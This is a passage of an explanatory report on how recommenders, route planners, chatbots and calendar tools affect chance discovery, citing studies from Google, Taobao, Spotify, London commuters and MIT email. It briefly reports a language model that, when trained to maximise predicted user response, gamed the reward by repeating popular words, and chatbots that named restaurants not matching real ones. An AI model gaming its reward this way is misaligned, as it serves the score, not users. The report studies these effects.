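Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe their original design in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*. They sort short videos into 761 topics and give a language model two that a viewer has watched recently. The model then names a third, new topic. In the paper's example, the viewer has watched videos about buses and tropical fruit, and the model names sharks and other sea life. An ordinary recommender then picks videos from the new topic. A language model is too slow to run every time someone opens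 the app, so the engineers compute its answers for all 761 × 761 = 579,121 pairs in advance, and the service looks them up.

Some of the proposed topics had no sensible connection to the viewer's interests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, first tried to fix this by training the model directly to maximize a predicted user response. Instead of exploring, the model soon began repeating widely popular words that scored well, such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys". After 5,000 training steps, only 2 percent of its answers were in the right format, down from more than 99 percent.

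They solved this with two models. One proposes five times as many new topics as the service needs, and the other picks those that similar viewers have responded to well. The new system's recommendations were slightly less novel than the first design's, but still included a larger share of new topics than those from any other part of the recommender. People also responded better to its videos than to those from systems built purely to match known tastes, and the platform now uses it.

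More recent gains at Google are real but tiny. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that puts each of a viewer's interests into words and proposes three related new ones. In a test of more than 30 days, watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04 percent. For watch time, that is about a second and a half per hour. Few individuals could notice this, but it adds up on a platform with billions of users.

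In the same test, videos from proposed new interests appeared 41 percent less often than videos from existing interests, but people were 13.6 percent more likely to watch them when they appeared. The researchers conclude that the final ranking stage, which chooses among candidates from all sources, is poor at surfacing novel videos. The service may be passing over videos that people would like, or the ranking stage may have let through only the most promising novel videos, in which case showing more of them would lower the average watch rate. An experiment that showed people a random sample of the rejected novel videos would settle this.

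Google also surveyed thousands of American users, and 71 percent were strongly interested in more videos on a topic the model had named. But the survey asked only about topics they already watched, not the proposed new ones.

### Shops and podcasts

Taobao has gone further than Google by deliberately giving surprising products more prominence. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (Xi, Weng et al., 2025) describes its system, SERAL. A language model condenses a shopper's long history into a short profile. A second model uses the profile to write the title of a product the shopper might find surprising and appealing, and a search finds real products that match. The engineers then raise these products' scores in the final ranking, because that stage was designed for accuracy.

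The second model learned what counts as surprising mostly from larger language models, which rated its suggestions from 1 to 6. Human annotators helped in close cases. Shoppers weren't asked, even though language models' ratings of serendipity have agreed only weakly with users' own.

In a two-week test of SERAL, products that were new to the shopper rose from 18.3 to 24.0 percent of everything displayed, a relative increase of 31 percent. Clicks on these products rose by 29.6 percent and purchases by 27.6 percent. If the total number of products displayed stayed about the same, SERAL increased clicks by showing more unfamiliar products, each about as likely to be clicked as before.

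Total purchases on the page fell by 0.7 percent in that test. Taobao also spent four months comparing users who had its full set of serendipity features with a small group who had none. Total purchases were 1 percent higher with the features, and the number of people who scrolled past more than 200 products was 3 percent higher. This fits Knight's model, which predicts immediate losses and slower gains. But the four-month test covered several features besides the new model, so the change from a loss to a gain may have nothing to do with time.

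Exploration might also improve the rest of a recommender. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a test on 10 percent of the users of Dewu, another Chinese shopping app. It argues that once people respond to an interest suggested by a language model, the ordinary parts of the recommender learn from those responses and pursue the interest too. The feedback loop that Chaney and colleagues simulated would then support exploration. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the paper compares the novelty of products that some parts of the system retrieved with the novelty of products that the control group actually saw.

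GLIDE, Spotify's podcast system, had the largest reported gain in first-time listening. D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues (2026) built it on a small open language model, as they describe in *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify*. They turned each episode's title and description into four codes that run from general to specific, such as news to sports news, and trained the model to read and write these codes alongside ordinary words. The model gets a listener's recent episodes, a summary of their long-term tastes, and an instruction to recommend either a familiar or an unfamiliar show. It writes the codes of 30 episodes, which compete with candidates from other sources for a place on the home screen.

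The instruction matters because logs contain more returns to half-forgotten shows than first plays of new ones, so a model trained on both without distinguishing them becomes biased towards the half-forgotten shows. With the instruction, GLIDE was 11.8 percent better at retrieving shows that listeners had never played but went on to try.

Spotify tested GLIDE for 21 days on active podcast listeners in English-speaking countries. Plays of "non-habitual" shows, which the listener had played for less than ten minutes in the past 28 days, rose by 5.4 percent per user. Plays of shows entirely new to the listener rose by 14.3 percent. Overall engagement and satisfaction didn't fall. The paper doesn't give the starting level, so the benefit is hard to picture. If the average listener tried one new show in three weeks, that rise would mean one extra new show for every seven people.

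During development, one version of GLIDE scored higher than another on the standard offline measure, but Spotify employees and a language model acting as judge both rated it lower. A company that relied on the offline score alone would have launched the lower-rated version. That version scored well because it recommended more popular episodes, a problem Herlocker and colleagues had warned about in 2004.

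### What the logs count as a discovery

These services need a definition of novelty that they can apply to millions of people without asking them anything. Each definition includes some things that nobody would call a discovery.

| Test | What counts as new | Something that could count |
|---|---|---|
| Google's multiplied reward | A topic the user hasn't responded to in the past week | Disco she has always loved, after eight days of folk |
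| Taobao | A category, brand or seller the shopper hasn't seen in the last ten days of visits | The light bulbs she buys every year |
| Spotify, non-habitual shows | Less than ten minutes of listening in 28 days | Her favourite podcast, back from its summer break |
| Spotify, new shows | A show she has never played | A show she tries once and abandons |

Under Google's one-week rule, 19 percent of the interactions in its data counted as discoveries of a new interest. That is probably too high, because few people find a new interest in every fifth thing they enjoy. Extending the window to a year lowered the figure only to 12 percent.

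A stricter definition of novelty isn't necessarily better for users. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, count a video as serendipitous if it shares the previous video's broad topic but not its narrow one. A video on rye bread after one on sourdough might qualify. In their platform's logs, people were significantly more satisfied with such videos than with ones on the same narrow topic. This agrees with the Taobao surveys, in which shoppers' pleasant surprises were usually close to something they had looked at recently. This suggests that people like small departures from what they know, but the logs provide little evidence about larger ones, such as the documentary that turned a fantasy fan into a vegetarian.

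Apart from the MovieLens experiment, all these results come from companies testing their own products. These companies have enough users to detect very small effects, and they publish some disappointing results, such as the entropy bonus and Taobao's initial fall in purchases. But they choose which tests to publish, and outsiders can't find out how many attempts at exploration failed.

The companies also judge exploration mainly by how much people use the service. This may be a fair test of whether exploration is good for business, but it favours discoveries that keep people in the app. If the new wave fan from the Belgian interviews now goes to parties on evenings when he used to stream music, his discovery would count as a loss in a test based on listening time.

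## Evidence on route planners and place recommendations

A route planner may log little beyond the trip itself. Its records don't show whether the walker enjoyed a street or found a good café on it, whereas a streaming service can at least log whether someone played an unfamiliar song. Google and Taobao have run large live tests of exploration, but there are no such tests for route planners. The evidence instead comes from street ratings, a transport strike, GPS tracking, a survey and simulations.

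### What the shortest path leaves out

If Ines faced the earlier choice between a 14-minute main road and a 16-minute route through the market on her walk to the station every morning, the planner would pick the main road. It would do so even if the market route were only one second longer, because it compares only total travel times.

An engineer could give the market a value in minutes by subtracting a bonus b from the cost of that route:

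cost of the market route = 16 − b

The planner now picks the market whenever b is greater than 2. But to set b sensibly, the engineer has to know how often Ines finds something there. If it happens on one walk in 20, she walks an average of 2 × 20 = 40 extra minutes for each find. She might think that's worth it for a stall that sells Malian records, but not for slightly better apples.

A fixed bonus would also stop working after a while. With b at 3, the planner sends her through the market every day, and within a few months she may be more likely to come across something unexpected on the main road. To keep producing chance discoveries, the planner would have to record where she has been and vary the route.

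Varying a route doesn't always make the trip longer. If the streets form a regular grid and the station is five blocks east and five blocks north, there are 252 equally short routes, about one for every working day of the year. A planner that always breaks ties the same way will show only one of them. Real streets have hills and traffic lights, so exact ties are rarer, but near ties should be common in a dense city.

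### Routes chosen for pleasure

Quercia, Schifanella and Aiello (2014), in *The Shortest Path to Happiness*, built a planner with a different objective. They divided central London into 532 squares, each 200 metres across, and scored them using votes from a website where visitors saw two street scenes and chose the one that looked more beautiful, quieter or happier. Over four months, 3,301 people took part.

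The planner lists the shortest paths between two points in increasing order of length and averages the ranks of the squares along each one. It keeps the path with the best average and stops once longer paths bring too little improvement. It does this separately for beauty, quiet and happiness.

The researchers tested it on 190 trips between London landmarks. The chosen routes scored 26 to 30 percent better than the shortest ones on the quality they were meant to improve, though the researchers point out that any working version would raise those scores. The more useful result is that the routes were 12 percent longer on average, which the researchers put at about seven and a half minutes. The increase was proportionally larger for short trips, which leave less room to reach a pleasant street without a detour. For destinations a kilometre away, the routes were about 40 percent longer, or five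 extra minutes at the researchers' walking pace. Ines's two-minute detour through the market would add less time than either.

Thirty Londoners then judged routes from Euston Square to the Tate Modern gallery without knowing which was which. They imagined three situations: taking a friend who was feeling down, looking for quiet after a day of crowds and traffic, and showing the city to a visitor who loves beautiful things. They rated the shortest path lowest in all three. In Boston, 54 people also rated the shortest path lower than one the planner had chosen using the tags on Flickr photographs.

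The participants looked at routes on a map but didn't walk them. None of the Londoners noticed the extra walking time, though they might have if they had walked the routes. They also rated routes for special occasions, when people are more willing to take a detour than on the way to work.

A pleasant route can also be predictable. The planner gives everyone the same beautiful path every time, so a commuter would soon know it by heart. Some of its goals may even make chance finds less likely. Participants mostly disliked busy places, but they disagreed about busy streets full of shops and cafés. One found Charlotte Street "funky", and another thought the crowds there wouldn't cheer anybody up. A planner that optimized for quiet would probably route Ines away from the market.

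### A strike that made people explore

People can miss better routes even when software isn't the cause. The evidence comes from a strike on the London Underground on 5 and 6 February 2014, which closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used records from Oyster, the city's electronic travel card, to see whether commuters went back to their old journeys afterwards.

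They followed 18,113 people who had travelled in the morning rush on every ordinary working day between 19 January and 15 February and on at least one strike day. To estimate how many changed their journey for good, they took the 6,946 who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike and compared those who switched to a different one during the strike with those who didn't. On 14 February, a week after the stations reopened, the share making a different journey from their pre-strike one was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had switched during the strike.

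That figure depends on who counts as having had to explore. The difference is 2.6 points if we count people whose usual first or last station closed, and between 1.2 and 2.8 points if we count people whose trips took much more or less time than usual. Larcom and colleagues prefer the highest figure because the other definitions put some people who had to explore in the comparison group. For example, the station definition treats a commuter whose connecting station closed as unaffected. But people who left their usual journey partly chose to do so, and they may have been more willing to change anyway, so the true difference could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8 points.

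The people in the strike group also cut their travel time by about 1 percent more than the others, an average of 20 seconds on a 32-minute trip. If the whole gain went to the 5 percent who switched, they would have saved an average of more than six minutes each way. That is a large saving on such a short trip, so part of the gain may have another cause.

One reason commuters hadn't found these routes before is that the Underground map shows the order of stations but distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, yet plenty of people take the train between them. Commuters were more likely to switch routes if they lived or worked where the map was more distorted. The map also doesn't show speed, and average speeds ranged from 15 to 47 kilometres an hour across lines. There was weaker evidence that people on slow lines were more likely to switch.

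The researchers think people also explored too little. They calculated that staying with the old route would have been rational only if trying a new one for a single day cost more than £380. The calculation assumes that the time saving would last four years, although the records end about a week after the strike. In the 2017 published version, Larcom and colleagues conclude more cautiously that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

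They also estimated that the strike did commuters more good than harm, because a few people's lasting gains outweighed two days of delays for everyone else. Willems told the University of Oxford that people who experiment as little as London's commuters may benefit from such constraints in the long run.

Habit and a misleading map kept these commuters on the wrong route. A planner that used the real distances and train speeds could have shown many of them the faster journey without a strike, although critics of planners could take the finding as evidence that people benefit when something pushes them off their usual path. Londoners could already use journey planners in 2014, which suggests that a planner does little for people who never look up a trip they make every day.

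A planner would have been less likely to suggest some of the other finds. Larcom and colleagues quote news reports about one commuter who discovered the river boat and another who enjoyed walking from Liverpool Street so much that he thought of giving up the Circle line. If the boat takes ten minutes longer than the train, a planner that minimizes time will rank it lower.

### Varied days and good moods

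The best-known evidence that varied surroundings are good for people comes from a 2020 paper by Heller, Shi and colleagues, *Association between real-world experiential diversity and positive affect*. They tracked the phones of young adults in New York and Miami for three to four months, asked about their mood every other day, and analysed data from 122 people aged 18 to 31.

They measured variety by "roaming entropy", which applies the entropy formula from the Spotify podcast experiment to the places where people spend their day.

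On days with higher roaming entropy, people reported more positive feelings, such as being happy, excited or relaxed. Roaming entropy was not linked to negative feelings. The researchers adjusted for distance travelled, day of the week and weather, among other things. The number of new places, meaning those a person hadn't visited earlier in the tracking period, predicted positive feelings better than roaming entropy did. When the researchers put both in the same model, only the number of new places still predicted positive feelings.

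This fits the idea that people enjoy novelty, but they may also go out more when they already feel good. In the University of Miami's account, Heller and a co-author say positive emotions may drive people to seek rewarding experiences more often. Visiting more new places predicted a better mood the next day, but a better mood also predicted visiting more new places the next day. A long weekend with a visiting friend would produce the same pattern even if neither caused the other. Heller and colleagues say researchers would need to change people's mood or their exposure to new places directly to show cause and effect.

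Even if new places do improve mood, the finding isn't evidence against planners. Heller and colleagues didn't record who used one, and people presumably meant to go to most of the new places. Someone who follows her phone to a restaurant across town gets a high score for the day, but GPS data don't show whether she came across anything unexpected there.

### When everyone follows directions

A route planner can also change a city by sending many people the same way. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They gave some cars routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. The rest took roughly the fastest route, with small random errors to imitate drivers who don't know the roads perfectly. They then counted the stretches of road used by at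 least one car.

When every car followed a navigation service, the number of roads in use was 12 to 14 percent lower in Florence, 10 to 14 percent lower in Rome and 4 to 7 percent lower in Milan than when none did. Traffic moved towards highways and other main roads. When fewer than about a quarter to a half of drivers used a service, the number of roads in use rose by about 1 percent at most.

So the effect depends on how many people use the tool, which a test on a small group of drivers would miss. It also depends on whom the tool's users are compared with. The unguided drivers in this simulation all try to take the fastest route but make small mistakes, and none of them choose a route for its scenery. Some of the lost variety therefore comes from removing those mistakes.

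The count describes the whole city, so it is a form of aggregate diversity. It covers a single rush hour and can't show whether any one driver sees fewer places over a year. Drivers also have less chance than walkers to stop for something that catches their eye. Side streets might become nicer places to wander if guided traffic leaves them for the main roads. However, Cornacchia and colleagues cite other research in which navigation sent cars from highways onto local streets and past tourist sights.

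Developers measure other effects of route planners, such as travel time and emissions. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) uses a simulation of Salt Lake City to estimate how real-time directions change both. According to Cornacchia and colleagues, it found an average time saving of 6.5 percent. That is about two minutes on a half-hour drive, the same as Ines saves by skipping the market. Neither simulation measures what people come across on the way.

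### Apps that choose the destination

Apps that recommend restaurants, bars and things to do influence discovery more than directions do, because they determine the destination. In *Serendipity in the city*, Smets, Vannieuwenhuyze and Ballon (2021) surveyed 1,641 people in Brussels and Flanders about such recommendations, asking half about restaurants and bars and half about activities. People who never used apps or websites for this skipped the questions.

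Users rated how often recommendations pleasantly surprised them at an average of 3.0 out of 5 for restaurants and bars and 2.8 for activities. Pleasant surprise was associated mainly with recommendations that suited people and, to a lesser extent, with ones they hadn't known about. Variety didn't seem to help. People who reported more pleasant surprises were more likely to say they followed the recommendations, particularly for activities, where the standardized coefficient was 0.39. The link between pleasant surprise and satisfaction was much weaker, at 0.13.

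This is roughly what the Taobao shoppers reported, except that surprise was more strongly linked to satisfaction among them. If the finding is right, a company that wants people to act on its suggestions has a commercial reason to surprise them. But people answered from memory, in one sitting, about their own behaviour. The survey also ran in March and April 2020, and Belgium's restaurants and bars were closed for most of that time because of the pandemic. It also can't show whether users had more pleasant surprises than people who chose restaurants by walking past them.

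Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) used simulations in *The urban impact of AI* to study what happens when such a recommender learns from visits it has caused. They used the location-sharing app Foursquare's records of about 166,000 visits by 1,083 people in New York, and repeated the analysis for Tokyo. Simulated people kept their real plans, such as going to a restaurant, but either followed a recommendation or chose the venue themselves. Their own choices came from a standard model of movement, in which people mostly return to familiar places and sometimes try a new one nearby. The recommender was retrained every week.

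As people followed more recommendations, each person's visits became more evenly spread over venues with every algorithm, but visits across the whole city became more concentrated with several of them. In the most extreme case, the Gini coefficient for venues rose by about 47 percent. One algorithm, which recommends venues similar to those a person has already visited, made the city's visits slightly more equal. The overall pattern resembles the effect of the "also bought" panel in the Canadian shop. As with the listening records, though, a more even spread of visits doesn't show that anyone discovered more.

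In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) made the simulation more realistic by using GPS records from Boston, Chicago, Detroit and San Francisco and limiting how many customers each restaurant could take. They ran the feedback loop for three simulated years. The table gives the results for Boston. Accuracy is how well an algorithm predicted people's real visits.

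| What the algorithm relies on | Accuracy | Food venues with no simulated visits at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The places a person already visits most | 0.322 | 46% |
| Venues that share visitors with those places | 0.308 | 21% |
| The visits of similar people | 0.271 | 62% |
| Where everyone tends to go next | 0.066 | 47% |

The most accurate algorithm sends people back to their usual places. It predicts well because people tend to repeat their habits, but it seems unlikely to help anyone discover anything. The test rewards obvious suggestions, as Herlocker and colleagues warned in 2004. The second algorithm predicted almost as well and left less than half as many venues empty as the first. The most accurate algorithm also made people in all four areas 15 to 21 percent more segregated by income than they really are, measured by who else was in the venues they visited.

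Weekly retraining caused more than half of the empty venues in every area. Once a restaurant has had no simulated visits for four months, it drops out of the training data and the system never recommends it again. Real restaurants can attract customers again in other ways, such as through a new sign or a newspaper review. An empty venue in the simulation may not have closed, because the researchers left the visits of tens or hundreds of thousands of other people unchanged. In the main version, simulated residents follow a recommendation on every food trip, which real people don't.

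Weng and colleagues also tried a simple repair, which mixes the algorithm's score with a score for being little visited:

new score = (1 − λ) × algorithm's score + λ × obscurity score

Suppose a famous restaurant scores 1 with the algorithm and 0 for obscurity, and a little-known one scores 0.6 and 1. If λ, the weight on obscurity, is 0.35, the famous one gets 0.65 and the little-known one gets 0.74, so the little-known one ranks first. In the Boston simulation, adjustments that reduced accuracy by no more than 15 percent cut the share of empty venues by between 54 and 75 percent. That helps restaurants but might help diners less. The simulation doesn't include how the food tastes, so it can't distinguish good little-known restaurants from ones people avoid for good reason.

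Luca Pappalardo of Italy's National Research Council co-wrote all three of these simulations, one of traffic and two of venues. The two venue simulations also share much of their design, so the three are not independent confirmations.

### Asking a chatbot where to go

Many people now ask a language model instead. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, sent five models nearly a million requests for restaurant recommendations, covering 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities. Each request came from one of 320 invented people, who differed in age, sex, income and whether they lived locally. Chen, Weng and Moro also worked on the simulation of Boston and the other American cities, but this Chen is not the Chen of the Taobao or Google research.

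On average, the models never mentioned 94 percent of the real restaurants in a neighbourhood, whoever was asking. About 31 percent of the restaurants they named did not match any real restaurant in the area. Newer models did better but still left out more than 90 percent. Giving one of them web search didn't improve its coverage, which fell in three of the cities.

The researchers then gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants in each neighbourhood and told them to choose ten. The models almost entirely stopped inventing restaurants, but they still never chose about 41 percent of the places on the list. If a model had picked ten at random for each of the 320 people, practically every restaurant would have come up at least once, so chance can't explain the omissions.

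This is strong evidence that chatbots send different people to the same places, but weaker evidence that they send people only to famous ones. The models recommended less visited restaurants to people with high incomes, and to tourists rather than locals. In a simulation where people followed the advice, business moved from chains and fast food to independent restaurants. A visitor who would otherwise have eaten at a chain might well discover more with the chatbot.

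Chatbots seem to favor famous places more when they recommend sights and whole cities. *The Concentrated City* (Paül i Agustí, 2025) compared the Barcelona heritage sites that ChatGPT recommended with those that tourists had shared on Instagram. ChatGPT recommended far fewer sites, and they were closer together. In a test described in *SynthTRIPs* (2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro chose from a list of 200 cities and picked popular ones 77 percent of the time, even when the request asked for somewhere less popular. For someone who wanted a "less-visited European city", its suggestions included Prague and Budapest. In the travel advice examined in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), London accounted for every mention of a place in its region, and Paris for 94 percent of the mentions in its own.

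The models in the last two tests are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may follow such requests better. The Instagram comparison is also a little unfair, because photographs from many tourists will cover more of Barcelona than one chatbot's advice. A guidebook's list of highlights or a hotel receptionist's suggestions might be just as narrow as the chatbot's.

Still, recommending famous sights helps travellers little. *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* (2026), a review of travel recommenders, points out that tourists can easily find popular places in a guidebook. It also notes that mood, weather and the stage of the trip often influence their choices more than their long-term tastes do. A traveller caught in the rain outside a full museum may find an unexpected suggestion more useful than she would have when planning the trip at home.

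None of these tests followed real travellers. People can ask a chatbot for something less obvious, ignore its answer, or wander off on the way to the place it named.

### The missing evidence on chance encounters

There is no direct evidence on whether navigation apps reduce chance encounters. The simulations show how directions could concentrate traffic, and Heller and colleagues link new places with better moods. But none of these researchers compared how many unexpected finds people made with and without a planner, or asked whether people missed the ones they lost. For apps that recommend places, Mauro and colleagues report that no researchers outside the companies have yet experimentally tested the effects of the real services.

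Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A planner might keep people on main roads and looking at a screen, but it might also give them the confidence to explore an unfamiliar district, since they know they can find their way back.

A navigation company could test part of this cheaply. Among walkers who agree to take part, it could show a random group a different route each day, always within two minutes of the fastest, and show the rest the fastest route as usual. A month later, it could ask both groups whether they had come across anything they were glad to find and whether they had been back. To measure the planner's own effect, it would need a third group that walks without directions. If those walkers resemble London's commuters, many will take the same road every day.

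## Evidence on schedules and chance meetings

A calendar tool can affect how much people enjoy the time it organizes and whom they run into. Researchers have studied parts of both questions, but mostly through schedules, conversations and shared workplaces in general, so applying their results to software requires a further inference.

### Fun at a fixed time

On a trip home to Turkey, the marketing researcher Selin Malkoc scheduled most of her reunions so that she could fit everything in. She soon felt reluctant about them and caught herself saying, "I have to go get lunch with my friend" (*How scheduling takes the fun out of free time*, Washington University in St. Louis, 2016). She and Gabriela Tonietto then ran 13 studies of scheduled leisure, which they describe in *The Calendar Mindset* (2016).

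Most of these studies asked people to imagine a situation. In one, 163 students imagined getting frozen yogurt with a friend. Some imagined they had agreed the day before to meet at 4 p.m. Others imagined they had agreed to go at some point during a gap of a few hours. The rest imagined running into the friend after class and going straight away. The students rated feelings such as excitement and reluctance, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. It averaged 4.92 with a set time, 5.28 with a loose plan and 5.42 after the chance meeting. The difference between the last two was small enough to be due to chance.

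Tonietto and Malkoc conclude that fixed times make leisure less appealing, rather than that spontaneity makes it more appealing. Students who imagined bumping into a friend looked forward to the yogurt about as much as those with a loose plan, which weakens the study as evidence for the value of serendipity. A calendar tool could avoid this effect by proposing "Thursday afternoon" instead of 3 p.m., without leaving the meeting to chance.

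They think this happens because a set time makes an activity feel less free-flowing and more like a chore. Consistent with this, scheduling made people less keen on an imagined test drive but did not change how they felt about an imagined car wash, which already felt like work. The finding therefore gives little reason to think that fixed times spoil ordinary work meetings.

Two of the studies used real activities. In the first, 160 online workers chose a funny or entertaining video. Some watched it immediately, and others picked a time to watch it over the next couple of days. People who had scheduled the video enjoyed it slightly less (5.43 out of 7, compared with 5.83). The difference barely reached statistical significance, and some people may have lost interest in their choice while they waited.

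The second study dealt with that problem by making everyone wait. The researchers gave 148 students studying for final exams a ticket each for free coffee and a cookie. Half the tickets were meant for a time the student chose, such as 6:45 p.m., and the others were good for any time in a two-hour window.

| | Set time | Two-hour window |
|---|---|---|
| Students who got a ticket | 67 | 81 |
| Share who used it | 49% | 26% |
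| Enjoyment of the break, out of 9 | 6.48 | 7.57 |

The students with a window enjoyed the break more, but far fewer of them came. Perhaps only the keenest did, while a set time also brought in students who were less keen. Suppose the keenest 26 in every 100 would rate the break 7.57 with either ticket. The average for students with a set time would then fall to 6.48 if the other 23 who came rated it about 5.3. Tonietto and Malkoc checked that both groups had been studying for about five hours, but that doesn't show how much each student wanted the coffee.

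The set time may have produced more enjoyment in total. If students who stayed away count as zero, 100 tickets with a set time produce about 49 × 5.48 = 269 points, compared with about 26 × 6.57 = 171 for 100 tickets with a window. This exaggerates the advantage, because some students who stayed away may have taken a better break elsewhere. But a calendar tool that gets people to see their friends twice as often, and enjoy each visit a little less, could still leave them better off. Malkoc accepts that scheduling makes people more likely to do things, and Tonietto calls the choice "a balancing act".

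Research on how small changes in framing affect leisure also calls for caution. FORRT's *Time, money, and happiness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one failed replication of a study on whether putting a price on time affects people's ability to enjoy it. That study tested a different claim, so the failure doesn't refute the scheduling effect. But the evidence for that effect on real activities comes from a narrow result for videos and 54 students drinking coffee.

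### Free time between appointments

A schedule also affects the hours it leaves empty. *When an hour feels shorter*, by Tonietto, Malkoc and Nowlis, reports eight studies in which an hour before an appointment felt shorter than an hour with nothing after it. Redmond (2026), in *Rutgers study*, describes seven surveys of more than 2,300 people by Tonietto and other researchers. When an obligation was cancelled, people felt that the free hour was longer than one they had planned on, and they chose longer activities to fill it. An employee might walk to a nearby coffee shop, for example, instead of getting a cup in the breakroom.

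If people who feel they have more time are more willing to linger or wander, a tool that schedules meetings back to back could help chance discovery. Suppose Ines is at work from 1 to 5 and has two one-hour meetings. If they start at 2 and 4, she has two separate free hours, each ending with a meeting. If the tool moves them to 1 and 2, she is free from 3 to 5 with no appointment to watch for. But the tool would do harm if it then offered those two hours to her colleagues.

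Cancelled meetings are harder to build into a tool. Tonietto advises managers against scheduling meetings they intend to cancel, partly because employees would come to expect the free time. A calendar tool that released an hour every Wednesday would have the same problem. The surveys also covered how people see and use their time rather than whether they made chance discoveries, and a longer coffee break doesn't necessarily lead to one.

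### Strangers on a train

People pass up many chance meetings even when they have time to talk and someone is sitting next to them. Engelking (2014), in *You'd Be Happier If You Talked to Strangers More Often*, describes several experiments that the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder ran on trains and buses in the Chicago area, starting with more than 100 commuters at a station in Homewood, Illinois. The researchers asked some commuters to talk to a stranger, some to sit alone with their thoughts and some to do whatever they usually did. The people who talked had the most pleasant journeys, but other commuters, asked only to imagine the three situations, predicted that talking would be the least pleasant.

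The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that these results might be specific to urban America. In *Hello, stranger?*, Schroeder, Lyons and Epley repeated the experiment with 383 people travelling into or out of London. Each commuter made a prediction on the platform and reported back after the journey. The researchers averaged answers about happiness, sadness and pleasantness into a score from −3 to 3, where 0 meant the same as a normal commute.

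| What the researchers asked commuters to do | Predicted score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to a stranger | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sit alone with their thoughts | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Do what they normally do | 0.19 | 0.41 |

The benefit of talking replicated. People randomly assigned to talk reported better journeys than the other two groups. They also felt they had learned more, and they felt no less productive.

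The benefit may be somewhat smaller than it looks. About 11 percent of the people asked to talk dropped out on hearing the instructions, compared with 1 percent of those asked to sit alone, and they may have been the people who would have enjoyed talking least. On the other hand, the researchers kept everyone who finished the survey in the analysis, including the 22 percent of the talking group who never had a conversation. Most of the non-talkers who gave a reason described trouble finding someone to talk to rather than being rebuffed.

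The mistaken prediction didn't replicate. Londoners expected talking to be the most pleasant of the three options, and it was. They underestimated how pleasant it would be by 0.16 points, less than the 0.22 points for a normal journey. Yet only 14 percent of the commuters said they regularly talked to others on the train, so they were staying quiet for some reason other than a low opinion of conversation.

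Schroeder and colleagues found that a likely reason was a difference in their instructions. In Chicago they had asked people to imagine *trying* to have a conversation, but in London they accidentally used an earlier version that led people to imagine succeeding. When they tested both wordings on 148 London commuters, people who imagined succeeding predicted a score of 1.00, and people who imagined trying predicted 0.48. The wording made no difference to predictions about sitting alone or travelling as normal. The researchers conclude that people worry more about starting a conversation than about having one. Even with the word "trying", though, Londoners didn't expect talking to be worse than silence, so the Chicago commuters' pessimism may not be universal.

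All these experiments measured a single journey, so they can't rule out that a pleasant chat could become a burden when repeated through the week. The Psychologist raised the possibility that regular commuters avoid talking because they fear getting stuck with the same person every day.

### What a tool would learn from reluctant people

A tool that learns from people's choices would stop suggesting meetings they keep declining, even ones they might have enjoyed. Suppose Ines's calendar tool offers her coffee each week with a colleague she has never met. She expects the first few minutes to be awkward, so she declines ten times, and the tool stops offering. The tool correctly predicts that she would decline again, but neither she nor its designers find out whether she would have enjoyed the coffee. The music curator in Knight's model has the same problem.

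Asking Ines what she wants would help only if the designers chose the question carefully. She might be keen on "a good conversation with someone from another team" but much less keen on "introducing yourself to someone from another team", even though the introduction leads to the conversation.

Experience doesn't correct people's undue pessimism about conversations for long either. In *Fleeting Generalization*, Atir and Epley (2026) ran three experiments that followed people after a conversation. At first, people were more optimistic about their next conversation, and their expectations were more accurate. Within one or two weeks, they were about as pessimistic as people who had not had the conversation. This happened whether the next conversation was with the same person or a different one, and after both shallow and deeper conversations. The optimism faded partly because people remembered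 the conversation as less pleasant than they had found it at the time.

Ines may enjoy a coffee she accepted and still decline the next invitation two weeks later. A tool trained on her acceptances would treat the refusal as evidence that the first coffee went badly. The designers would do better to ask her for a rating right after the coffee and give it more weight than her later refusals.

Unlike a crowded train, a scheduling tool can also introduce two willing people. If the main obstacle is making the first approach, the introduction removes it. Tonietto and Malkoc would expect scheduling the coffee to take away some of the fun, but many people would otherwise have no coffee at all. Whether the meeting counts as serendipity depends on the definition. Ines intended to meet somebody, but she didn't choose the person and couldn't have known what they would talk about.

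### Email after a campus closed

Many chance meetings at work happen without an introduction, when people pass each other in corridors. When the pandemic closed offices, researchers could study how people's contacts changed without these encounters. In *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022) studied the email of 2,834 faculty members and postdocs at MIT for 18 months from late December 2019. MIT stopped in-person research on 23 March 2020.

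They studied weak ties, the links between distant parts of a social network that bring people new information. They counted a tie as weak if the two people had no contacts in common. For example, if Ines emails a chemist whom none of her other contacts knows, their tie is weak. It stops being weak if the chemist also starts writing to Ines's office mate, because Ines and the chemist then have a contact in common.

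When the campus closed, the number of weak ties on an average weekday fell by 6 percent. The number of new weak ties, between people who had not been linked that way before, fell by 39 percent. The researchers found no significant change in the number of links within or between research units, but people became more likely to email the same people from one week to the next.

The pandemic changed much else in the same week, including travel, childcare and what people had to write to each other about. To allow for this, Carmody and colleagues estimated longer-term effects by comparing weekdays with weekends, when most researchers had not been in the office anyway. That comparison still can't remove a change that affected only working days. The pattern by distance is more convincing:

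- New weak ties between people in different labs less than 150 metres apart fell immediately and stayed lower.
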